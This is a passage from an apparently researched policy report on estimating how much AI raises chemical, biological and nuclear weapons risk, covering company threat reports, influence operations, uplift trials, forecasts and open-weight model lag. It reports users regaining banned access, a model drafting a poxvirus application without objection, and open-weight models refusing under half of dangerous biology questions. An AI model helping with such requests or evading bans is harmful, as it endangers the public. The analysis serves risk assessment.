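A ban doesn't establish what the user intended either. Anthropic told Volz that it had erred on the side of caution because missing a real weapons effort could have severe consequences. It closed the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its rules on where people may use Claude, which it could establish without deciding what the research was for. Headlines about "blocked" attempts to build biological weapons miss the difference between breaking those rules and trying to build a weapon.

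### Deception and disinformation

The experts Bajema and Zarka consulted saw disinformation and operational planning as more immediate risks than biological design. There was "overwhelming consensus" that generative AI could produce false information to obstruct the response to a biological attack, spread fear and increase casualties. The workshop discussions suggested that a staged or falsely attributed chemical attack could have more impact than a real one. False claims about nuclear capabilities or intentions could also lead a government to misjudge a crisis.

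The experts rated these risks as immediate largely because the tools already work and need no laboratory. Disinformation matters most once people believe that somebody has or has used a weapon, while investigators are working out what happened and governments are deciding whom to blame.

Anthropic's threat report also covers nine influence operations, in which people used Claude to spread political messages while hiding their identities. The operations came from Russia, Iran, Turkey and several other regions. One French advertising company published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, but most drew little visible response from real readers. The operations that reached the most real people used outlets that already had an audience, such as state radio and television. AI has made false stories easy to produce, but it has helped less with getting people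 to read them.

Officials shouldn't take too much comfort from this, because these operations mostly concerned elections and everyday politics. During a suspected chemical attack, frightened people would be looking for news, and a false report might spread in the hours before anyone could check it. The nine cases can't show how likely that is.

Other developers have found similar activity. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT for help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States.

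The companies disagree somewhat about how much AI has changed such work. OpenAI (2025) wrote that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and had not gained new offensive abilities from its models. A month later, Google (2025) reported that attackers had gone beyond saving time and were experimenting with new methods, including malicious software that uses AI to change its own code. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move towards "industrial-scale" use. Google's findings are mainly about hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack works, so they don't carry over to weapons that somebody has to build and test.

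### Whether anyone can check the record

Outsiders can't verify most of what Anthropic reports about weapons and biology, because the company published summaries instead of the conversations. In the chikungunya case, as The National (2026) points out, Anthropic treated the institution behind the grant as a reason for concern but didn't elaborate on the affiliation. Affiliation is one of the few strong clues to intent, so readers have to trust Anthropic on the part of the case they would most want to examine. Still, the company's reason for withholding names is sound, since it doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm and naming them could endanger them.

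Anthropic has a stake in how people read the cases. It was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the cases, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). In its threat report, Anthropic also accuses Chinese competitors of copying its models, and the company used its drone tests to argue for protecting democracies' lead in advanced chips. Critics had called its earlier warning about the Mythos model a marketing ploy, according to Small's *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision.’* (2026).

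Some people object more to the company's role than to its honesty. The physician Céline Gounder's central complaint is that Anthropic blocked the biology users voluntarily, without legal guardrails (Gounder 2026, in *Anthropic report*). John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies are making value judgements for society "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight". The record available to an assessor therefore depends on one company's definition of misuse, and the number of cases could change if the company changed its rules.

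Outside review can find mistakes. METR (2026) examined part of a different Anthropic document, its February risk report, and found what it called a significant issue: the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. After considering the corrections Anthropic planned to make, METR had no remaining complaint about how the company presented its evidence (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026). Readers of a threat report see only the company's summaries, so they can't find a mistake like that. Weber and another outside expert, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, read the September report before publication, but this is a much weaker check than examining the underlying accounts.

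Anthropic's best reply is that nobody else can see this activity. Governments, UN panels and independent investigators have traditionally reconstructed what weapons programmes did from recovered hardware and public sources, often long after the design work was done. An AI company may see that work while it is still a draft. Anthropic believes it is the first private company to publish evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. If companies stopped publishing because outsiders couldn't check the results, officials would lose the only public evidence of how such users work with AI.

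The threat report also contains admissions that reflect badly on the company. The people behind the chikungunya work regained access within days of the ban, and Opus 5 wrote the poxvirus application without objection. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left these out. Their inclusion makes deliberate whitewashing less likely, though it doesn't prove that the rest of the report is accurate.

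Some cases are easier to check than others. Outside investigators tipped Anthropic off about a Russian operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. In other influence cases, people can compare Claude's text with posts that appeared online. The public can't check an unpublished grant application this way, so an assessor should trust the influence cases more than the biology ones, even though the same company reported both. Officials may be able to check more than the public can, because Anthropic shared its chikungunya findings with government authorities.

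Even an accurate report covers only one company's customers. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), malicious users typically combine AI with ordinary tools such as websites and social media accounts, and some may use different AI models at different points in an operation. The Chinese user who worked on attacks against air defences ran a separate model on an internal network alongside Claude, and Anthropic couldn't see everything that model did. When a company reports that it gave a user little help, this is an estimate of that company's contribution only, and the user's total gain from AI may have been larger.

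## Combining the evidence into an estimate

Benchmarks, trials, threat reports and expert surveys each measure something different, and none measures risk. An official deciding how much to spend on prevention needs to know how often somebody might succeed with a weapon, and how much AI changes that number. The assessor needs a model of the whole effort to acquire and use a weapon, even a crude one, to estimate this from evidence such as a trial of novices growing cells.

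### Multiplying the stages

The simplest model multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of getting through each stage of the development pathway:

Expected events = attempts × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

Here p₁ is the chance of completing research and development, p₂ is the chance that an actor who has done so also completes acquisition, and so on up to delivery. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the same structure for cyberattacks and biological attacks.

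The numbers in this table are invented. The second column assumes that AI triples the chance of completing the research and has no other effect. The third assumes that AI raises the chance of success at every stage by 30%.

| Stage | Without AI | Large help with research only | Small help at every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Acquisition | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
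| Production | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Weaponisation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Delivery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| All five stages | 0.0036 | 0.0108 | 0.0134 |
| Expected successes in ten attempts | 0.036 | 0.108 | 0.134 |

Tripling the first stage triples the total, while raising all five stages by 30% multiplies it by about 3.7 (1.3^5). Small improvements at every stage can therefore raise the total more than a large improvement at one stage, even though a 30% gain in acquisition would attract little attention by itself.

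Small gains are also the hardest to detect. The Active Site trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a 30% improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, forecasts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". That forecast covers terrorism in general, including propaganda and recruitment, but if it also holds for WMD, the effect will be hard to detect in any single study.

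However, this result depends on AI helping at every stage. The experts in Bajema and Zarka's study, for example, expected it to give little help with weaponising biological agents. If AI gives a 30% gain in both research and acquisition but none at other stages, the total rises by 69%.

Help at one stage can also raise the total only so far, because no probability can exceed 1. Perfect delivery would only double the total in the table, while perfect production would multiply it by five, to 0.018. That is a larger increase than the small help at every stage produces, so an assessor should pay most attention to evidence about the hardest stage. Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. If a small group has a one in a million chance of obtaining fissile material, its chance of getting a bomb is still one in a million even if the other four stages are certain to succeed.

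### Where the multiplication goes wrong

People often multiply average success rates as if the stages were independent. This can make the estimate far too low, because an actor who is good at one stage tends to be good at others. Suppose that a project has five stages and that ten attempts are made, one by an expert team with an 80% chance of success at every stage and nine by amateurs with a 20% chance. The average chance at each stage is 26%, and multiplying the five averages together gives about 0.12%. But the expert team has a 33% chance of getting through all five stages, so the true average across the ten attempts is about 3.3%, which is 28 times higher.

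The novices in the Active Site trial showed the same pattern on a small scale. Far more of them completed the whole sequence than multiplying the separate success rates would suggest. Multiplication still works if the assessor does it separately for each kind of actor and uses conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of success at each stage for those who got through the earlier ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges that its stage probabilities don't vary with the attacker's skill and that it ignores correlation between stages.

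An actor may also have more than one way to complete a stage. If a buyer has two independent routes to the same goods, with chances of success of 0.2 and 0.25, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.8 × 0.75), or 0.4. Closing the better route still leaves the buyer with a chance of 0.2. A model with a single fixed number for acquisition would not include this remaining chance and might overstate the effect of an export control.

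Actors can also retry a stage after failing. Three independent tries at the production stage in the table would raise the chance of completing it from 0.2 to about 0.49. Each try costs money and risks exposure, so a government may be able to make more of them than a small group.

Defenders also adapt. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog post, argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before making it a thousand times as effective, and that governments would react drastically to the first small AI-assisted attack. The post also gives the best counterargument: bioterrorism is so rare and AI progress so fast that nobody may attempt an attack between those two points.

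Under the invented numbers, both points seem to have some force. Suppose there are ten attempts a decade, and AI has already made success ten times as likely as in the first column. The expected number of successful attacks is then 0.36 a decade, and there is about a 90% chance of none in any three years. But with one attempt a year on average, there is only about a 5% chance of three years without any attempt. A warning would therefore have to come from failed attempts, and somebody would have to notice them and find out whether AI had played a part.

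### Attempts and severity

The number of attempts is probably the least certain input, and AI may change it. Bajema and Zarka argue that intent remains decisive, which is one reason to expect little change. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* gives another, which is that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, reliable and easy to adapt. But Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, think AI-assisted planning will probably increase attempts, because it offers something like human guidance to someone working alone who wants to stay hidden.

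Extra attempts add little risk if the people making them are very unlikely to succeed. Adding 20 attempts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success each to the first column of the table would triple the number of attempts but raise the expected successes only from 0.036 to 0.038. Adding 20 attempts by people as capable as the original ten would triple the expected successes. An assessor therefore needs to estimate how capable the extra people are, as well as how many there are.

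The expected number of events also leaves out how bad each event would be. Kempkey and colleagues multiply attempts by the success rate and by severity to get expected harm. Severity ranges from a poisoning that kills one person to an epidemic, and AI could raise it without making success more likely. An average can also hide most of what an official cares about, since a health service that can cope with ten small attacks may not cope with one large one.

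### A published estimate

Luca Righetti of GovAI, a research organisation, puts serious estimates into a model of this kind in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025). He considers one narrow threat, a person or very small group who engineers a virus to start an epidemic. His model has six inputs: the number of people with a given level of education, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack causes an epidemic, and the number of deaths that would follow.

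He then supposes that, in a controlled trial, AI lets an additional 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering make a virus as complex as influenza, and that expert judges find the attack plans it helps to write satisfactory. He estimates that if both happened and nobody took countermeasures, the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000.

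Righetti's ranges around these figures are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% for the chance without AI and 0.15% to 13% for the chance with it. The overlap between the ranges isn't a good reason to doubt the increase, because many of the same unknowns affect both. For example, nobody knows how many people would try to start an epidemic, and a higher number would raise both estimates. The sevenfold increase is therefore probably more reliable than either percentage, though it depends on what Righetti assumes AI would change.

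One of those assumptions is that AI doubles the rate at which people without a biology doctorate make an attempt. This assumption doubles the estimated risk from these people even without any improvement in their skill, and no laboratory trial can test it.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the work and gave their own estimates. Their median estimates were similar but somewhat lower, with the annual chance rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Because the reviewers were responding to the work, their estimates don't independently confirm it.

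The Active Site trial offers a rough comparison with the first of his tests. Its results were consistent with a gain of at most about 6 percentage points, and its participants worked with an easier virus in a laboratory that somebody else had equipped. Their backgrounds differed somewhat from those of the graduates in his scenario, but the models of mid-2025 seem unlikely to have passed his test. No published trial shows whether the models of late 2026 would.

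*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is more cautious, concluding that the biological evidence is too thin to support a common numerical threshold for companies. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because although an estimate that runs from 0.15% to 13% is too wide to set a legal limit, officials can still use it to see which inputs matter most and where better evidence would help. The Relative Advantage Index for nuclear weapons has a similar use, since its results also depend on numbers someone had to choose.

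A model can only include threats that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* uses the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past experience, and proposes that analysts systematically invent and refine catastrophic scenarios. It recommends keeping the people who imagine the scenarios separate from those who assign the probabilities and costs. This makes sense, because people who have worked on a vivid scenario for a long time are poorly placed to judge how likely it is.

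### How well the experts predicted the trial

Most of the inputs to these models come from expert judgement, which assessors can rarely check. The Forecasting Research Institute was able to check it because the Active Site trial would produce a definite answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts to predict the share of novices in each group of the trial who would complete all three core tasks.

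| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most people overestimated both the novices and the AI. The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But none of the differences between groups was statistically significant, and the groups predicted only one trial, so this is weak evidence that forecasters generally predict better than specialists.

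The virologists greatly overestimated how many beginners could do the work at all, perhaps because people forget how hard a skill was to learn. But the gap between their two medians was 10 percentage points, close to the superforecasters' 8. The virologists therefore did about as well as the superforecasters at estimating the effect of AI, which is what an assessor of uplift wants to know.

The respondents also estimated the chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The estimates covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks. The median was 0.3%, but these well-informed respondents differed widely. A quarter said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more, which is at least 200 times higher.

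Three months later, 65 of the 77 learned the trial's result and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Only 40% of the forecasters lowered their estimates, although Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most did.

Even after finding out that they were wrong, respondents who thought novices were a small part of the danger had little reason to change their estimates. The trial tested only novices using the models of mid-2025, while the question covered accidents, skilled attackers and whatever models exist in 2028. The estimates also moved closer together, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so some may have just moved towards the other forecasts.

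Specialists have long disagreed about these risks. Righetti points out that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. He also mentions a 2005 survey for US senator Richard Lugar, in which experts put the chance of a CBRN attack within five years at 50%. A 50% forecast is hard to learn from because neither outcome would show it was wrong.

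An assessor needs expert judgement, but should ask experts for more than a number. Virologists are the right people to say which steps a beginner would find difficult, and people with a forecasting record may be better at turning that into a percentage. Asking both groups for a few predictions that can soon be checked gives the assessor some idea of whom to trust. For example, the respondents predicted that if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models, about 7% of the novices with AI would succeed. If 25% succeeded, the assessor would have reason to distrust the respondents' other estimates about AI too.

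### Predictions about a first attack

The Belfer Center team applied the same idea in its nine predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack. It used a pre-mortem, a method in which analysts suppose that something has gone wrong and work out how it probably happened.

According to *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), a Harvard Gazette interview with Stephen Casper, his team counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Some AI laws use the same thresholds. Setting the thresholds in advance stops anyone from deciding afterwards that an inconvenient case was too small to count.

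Casper also predicts that a very large attack will probably involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. Only an attack with a well-safeguarded closed model would count against this prediction, and after such an attack many people would conclude that the safeguards had been poor. To make the prediction testable, somebody would have to define "poorly safeguarded" now, for instance by the share of harmful requests that a model refuses in a specified test.

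Predictions about how an attack will happen don't give the probability of one, and they can't be tested until one occurs. A decade without an attack would leave all nine predictions untested. The first attack might also be a cyberattack, which would provide little evidence about WMD. An assessor therefore also needs to predict things that will be known sooner, such as the result of the next laboratory trial or the number of AI-assisted plots that police report by a certain date.

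### Wording the judgement

Officials will mostly read one or two sentences of an assessment, so those sentences have to include the uncertainty. British intelligence analysts use a "probability yardstick" that gives each phrase a numerical range. For example, "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%, and "realistic possibility" means 40% to just under 50%. Kempkey and colleagues use the yardstick to judge that AI-assisted planning is likely to raise the rates of attempts and successes in terrorism, and that more severe attacks are a realistic possibility.

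They also warn that these phrases describe the direction of a change but not its size. "Likely to raise the success rate" would be true even if the rate rose only from 0.0036 to 0.0037, so the assessor should also say how large the increase might be. Their judgements hold only if non-state actors get access to capable enough AI, a condition that a newspaper might well leave out.

The yardstick is also too coarse for WMD risks, because its lowest phrase, "remote chance", covers everything up to about 5%. Righetti's central estimates with and without AI both fall into that band, so an analyst who used only the official phrases would describe both the same way, despite a sevenfold increase in the risk of an epidemic. For rare events, an assessor should give the numbers, preferably as frequencies such as "about 1 in 700 a year, rising to about 1 in 100".

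Confidence, unlike probability, describes how good the evidence is and how far the estimate might move if more evidence came in. An analyst might give a 50% probability both to a fair coin landing heads and to a claim about a foreign laboratory they know nothing about, but would be highly confident only in the first estimate. Kempkey and colleagues give each group of judgements its own confidence level, with reasons. They are moderately confident about AI-assisted planning because there are documented plots, and least confident about AI helping armed groups to coordinate because there are no precedents.

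A complete judgement about the novice with a public model might read as follows. The numbers are only an illustration:

> A novice using the public AI models of December 2026 is probably (55–75%) between 1.2 and 3 times as likely to complete basic virology tasks as a novice with only a search engine. Confidence is low because the only large trial used models from mid-2025. The estimate assumes an equipped laboratory and does not cover acquisition, weaponisation or delivery. It would change if a repeat of the trial with current models found that novices with and without AI did equally well, or that those with AI succeeded five times as often.

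The last sentence is the easiest to leave out, but it is the one that commits the assessor to revising the estimate, especially if it includes the size of the change. Parry and colleagues asked their respondents how far their estimates would move after a repeat of the trial. If 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028 would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

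If novices account for a third of the 0.3% risk, and accidents and skilled actors account for the rest, a fivefold gain in the laboratory would little more than double the estimate. The novices' share would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%, and adding the other 0.2% gives 0.7%. The increase would be much larger if novices account for nearly all of the risk, and close to zero if they account for very little of it.

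## Why there is no single answer, and the errors assessors make

An official who receives a carefully limited estimate, such as one for a novice with a public chatbot, will often also want to know how much AI raises the danger from weapons of mass destruction as a whole. Bajema and Zarka discourage talk of "the impact of AI" in general, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uneven and often unexpected effects. They may be right, but their position is also convenient for researchers, and some of the reasons for it are better than others.

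In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) study how general-purpose technologies change military strength, using a definition from economics. Such a technology keeps improving for a long time, has many different uses across many industries, and depends on changes in other technologies for most of its benefits. Screws don't qualify because, although nearly every industry uses them, they only fasten things. Nuclear fission doesn't qualify either, because its military uses were few, even though they changed strategy. An analyst in 1945 could sensibly ask what fission would do for weapons, but the same question about electricity would have needed separate answers for searchlights, telegraphs, naval guns and submarines.

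One argument is that if AI resembles electricity, its effects on weapons programmes cannot be measured in a common unit, differ between users and are often indirect. There are also few past cases to learn from, nobody has all the relevant knowledge, and the technology changes before anyone can publish a study of it.

### Units and users

Existing tests measure different things in different units, so nobody can add up their results. One is scored in percentage points on a virology exam, another by the share of novices who grow cells, and another by the number of simulated drones that hit a vehicle. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing gains in written tests with gains in a laboratory. Even the evidence on uplift within biology is "ambiguous, uneven, and stage-specific", according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. Models already score so high on questions about the idea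 stage that there is little room to measure improvement. Trials with experts cover more of the pathway, but companies have no standard way of running them.

Risk does have a common unit, expected deaths per year. Righetti used it for one narrow threat, and somebody could do the same for every other threat and add up the results. But the total would depend heavily on a few inputs nobody knows, such as how many people would try to start an epidemic. It would be a poor guide because it would look like a measurement of AI but mostly reflect a guess about human intentions.

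Differences between users are harder to work around. Chan and colleagues write that a lone actor mainly gains information and help with troubleshooting, while an organised group can combine that help with its members' skills and equipment. An insider at a laboratory can bypass checks that would stop an outsider. A state may gain less in relative terms because it starts with more capability, but a modest improvement can matter more in absolute terms.

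Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.05% and a state team's from 20% to 25%. The novice's chance is five times what it was and the state team's has risen by a quarter, but the state team has gained 125 times as many percentage points. Depending on the measure, it would be true to say that AI helps novices most or that it helps states most. Better data wouldn't remove this ambiguity, but the ambiguity is a reason to publish several figures rather than none.

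Scholars also disagree about who gains most from general-purpose technologies. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that these technologies spread quickly from leaders to laggards, because private companies drive them and the fixed costs are low. Ding and Dafoe reply that an army can't electrify just by buying a dynamo. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was weak, and the country didn't reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. If AI follows that precedent, it should favour states with a strong AI industry. But a terrorist group has no army to transform and can use a chatbot that someone else built and runs, so the precedent is a better guide to state programmes than to small groups.

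### Slow and indirect effects

Early forecasts of how a general-purpose technology would be used have often been badly wrong. Ding and Dafoe mention that people first used the steam engine only to pump water out of mines, and that a US government survey in the late 1940s estimated that about 100 mainframe computers would meet the country's needs.

Electricity also took a long time to have its full effect on manufacturing productivity, from the 1870s, when industry began using dynamos, until the 1920s. Factory owners who simply replaced a central steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) puts the delay for major technologies of this kind at up to 20 or 30 years. Measured productivity can fall at first, because firms pay for retraining and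 reorganisation before they see the benefits. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) also treats technical capability, commercial scale and the adjustment of the labour market as separate stages.

Officials can't count on having 20 years, because that delay is the time a whole economy takes to reorganise, and an attacker doesn't need that. Some uses of a new technology also arrive early. Manufacturers put semiconductors into hearing aids and computers within a decade of the transistor's introduction, while the telephone industry, whose needs had largely inspired the research, took much longer to adopt them. AI could similarly help one small weapons project long before it changes most of them.

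The history is more useful as a warning about where to look. According to *AI and the Economy* (2026), the greatest effects of such technologies often come from the further innovations they make possible. Suppose drug companies use AI to make laboratory work cheaper and to run projects with smaller teams. A weapons programme could then benefit from AI without using it, by buying the cheaper services and hiring people from those companies. An assessor who counted only the programme's own AI tools would miss this benefit.

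Bajema and Zarka list smaller teams, cheaper DNA synthesis and spillover from the pharmaceutical industry among the forces to watch. Indirect gains like these are a good reason to distrust a single figure for biological weapons. They are a weaker reason for nuclear weapons, because commercial science overlaps much less with nuclear work.

### Few cases and divided knowledge

Bajema and Zarka found few historical cases of anyone combining AI with WMD, and the outcomes of Anthropic's misuse cases are mostly unknown. Analysts of nuclear terrorism have also always had few cases, so this problem isn't limited to general-purpose technologies. They have still produced estimates, though very different ones.

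Some of the missing evidence will remain unavailable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that researchers who test whether AI helps people develop weapons could inadvertently break national security laws or the biological and chemical weapons treaties. Publishing the results could also help an attacker. Researchers therefore often test harmless substitute tasks, such as making medicines or growing low-risk bacteria, and someone has to judge how well the results apply to weapons development. Much of the evidence on how states use AI is classified.

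Even the existing knowledge is split between organisations. *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026) points out that AI companies lack classified intelligence about what states and terrorists are trying to do. Governments have that intelligence, but they don't fully understand what the models can do and they lack the companies' data on suspicious users. If a customer asks about an obscure chemical that a foreign programme needs, the company might know only about the request, and an intelligence service only about the need.

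Safety measures can widen this gap. NTI (2026) notes that limiting access to biological models may prevent some misuse but also leaves outsiders knowing less about what the models can do. Companies also use unreleased models internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends controlled experiments to measure how much these models would help an expert insider compared with public ones.

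Institutions created this division and can partly undo it, as the US nuclear agency and Anthropic did when they tested a model in a classified setting. The division explains why a particular assessor lacks an answer today, but it doesn't show that no answer exists.

### Findings that go out of date

The pace of AI is a harder problem to solve. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, held a meeting of experts on AI and biology, and it published the findings seven months later in *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The Active Site trial was published about six months after its last laboratory session. Neither delay is long by academic standards.

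Bajema and Zarka's study is dated September 2025 and came out in January 2026. About eight months later, in September 2026, Anthropic could no longer give an assurance that its current models fell well short of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, as it had for 2025 models such as Claude Opus 4.

If the length of software task that AI agents can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's recent measurements suggest, it grows about tenfold in a year (2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10). Skill at software isn't skill at making weapons, so the danger needn't grow at the same rate. But a study of what agents can do may still describe systems much weaker than the ones its readers can use.

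Bajema and Zarka describe AI as being in "perpetual beta", meaning that developers release it while still working on it, and warn that nuclear experts may become complacent because their own field moves slowly. In *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security*, Berke, Herzog and colleagues (2026) ask developers to assess new abilities before release, because the effects may arrive before governments are ready for them.

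Repeating every study for every model isn't practical. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* sensibly suggests repeating uplift trials only after a significant advance in capability, but assessors then need a quicker test to decide when an advance is significant. Benchmarks are the obvious candidate. However, SecureBio, which makes some of the best-known biological benchmarks, says in its *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk is an open question. Assessors therefore can't be sure that a jump in scores will trigger a new trial at the right time.

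Some findings last much longer than others. The finding that chatbots give poor advice on failed experiments could be out of date within months, while the finding that a nuclear bomb needs fissile material will remain true. The success rate of novices without AI should also hold for a while, provided that the next trial recruits similar people and search engines don't change too much.

### How far open-weight models trail

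For open-weight models, assessors can estimate roughly how long a reassuring finding will last. Suppose a company's best closed model gains a dangerous ability, and safeguards keep most people from using that ability. Once an open-weight model has the same ability, anyone with suitable hardware can use it without those safeguards.

The latest estimate comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. He takes an open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. By this method, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

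Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary with the date and the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several of the research group's estimates, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by the UK's AI Security Institute. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a longer gap on those with private questions.

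| Date | What the tests measured | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| August 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
| September 2026 | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
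| December 2026 | General ability | 3 months (best American model: 6) | Raschka |
| Undated | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones | *How far behind are open models?* |

The table doesn't show a clear trend, because the rows measure different things. Even a single method gives different results from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The longer gap on private tests may mean that some developers prepare their models for the public ones.

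None of these estimates measures biology or chemistry, which is a serious limitation here. On the day of its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index. Anthropic judges that the model behind Fable 5.1 has crossed CB-1, its threshold for help with known weapons. Kimi's matching score doesn't show that it has crossed the threshold too, since models with equal general scores may differ a great deal in biology, but it is a good reason to test Kimi now.

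Open-weight models also refuse fewer dangerous requests. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that the most cautious model refused almost all of the dangerous biological questions it was asked, while the best-scoring open-weight model refused fewer than half. An actor without expensive computers may have to wait a little longer than the table suggests. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics processor matched the leading models within a year.

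As Raschka points out, companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. The lag between the best existing model and the best one anyone can download is therefore probably longer than the published figures, but outsiders can't measure it.

### Common errors

Treating AI as one thing is the easiest mistake to spot, because the sentence has "AI" as its subject and names no tool or user. A quick check is to replace "AI" with "a chatbot", then with "software that predicts pump failures". If either version is absurd, the original claim should have been more specific.

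Some writers infer the risk of an attack from a benchmark score without mentioning how a weapon would be produced or delivered. In April 2026, SecureBio tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the model beat every human expert score on SecureBio's fixed knowledge tests. Its results on multi-step tasks were strong but less conclusive. Neither kind of test involved physically making anything, and a headline might report only the first result.

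A physical demonstration can mislead in the same way. Hersman and Nelson describe how Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, brought test tubes to a 2023 briefing for White House officials. The tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and he said a chatbot had given him the recipe. This showed that the information was available, but Casagrande was an expert, and the demonstration couldn't show what he could have done without the chatbot or what a novice could have done with it.

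The opposite mistake is to read a null result as proof of safety. Chan and colleagues mention an early OpenAI study with 100 participants, which found at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain from GPT-4, and an early RAND exercise, which found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. A summary that reports "no significant difference" without a confidence interval, or without naming the model and the date, can be a sign of this mistake. It treats the failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none, often for all later models too. Not everyone finds the later laboratory trial reassuring either. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis contending that such studies understate the risk because people exaggerate how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is.

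Scenario writers tend to invent attackers who are more original than real ones. One can see this when a group chooses a new agent or trains its own model and the scenario gives no reason why an older method wouldn't do. The experts Bajema and Zarka interviewed often complained about this. But assessors can also overcorrect and underestimate attackers' originality. The missile developers in Yemen ran several copies of Claude at once, with different jobs, which was a fairly inventive use of an ordinary product.

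People who work with physical weapons sometimes make the reverse assumption, that software can't matter much. Bajema wrote in 2024 that this view had until recently been common in the nonproliferation field. People who hold it typically say "but they would still need a laboratory" and stop there. That is usually true, but an assessor should also ask how much of the remaining work consists of planning, buying, design and fixing faults, and whether a commercial laboratory would carry out instructions sent over the internet. Assessors should ask these questions even about nuclear weapons, where the conclusion may still hold.

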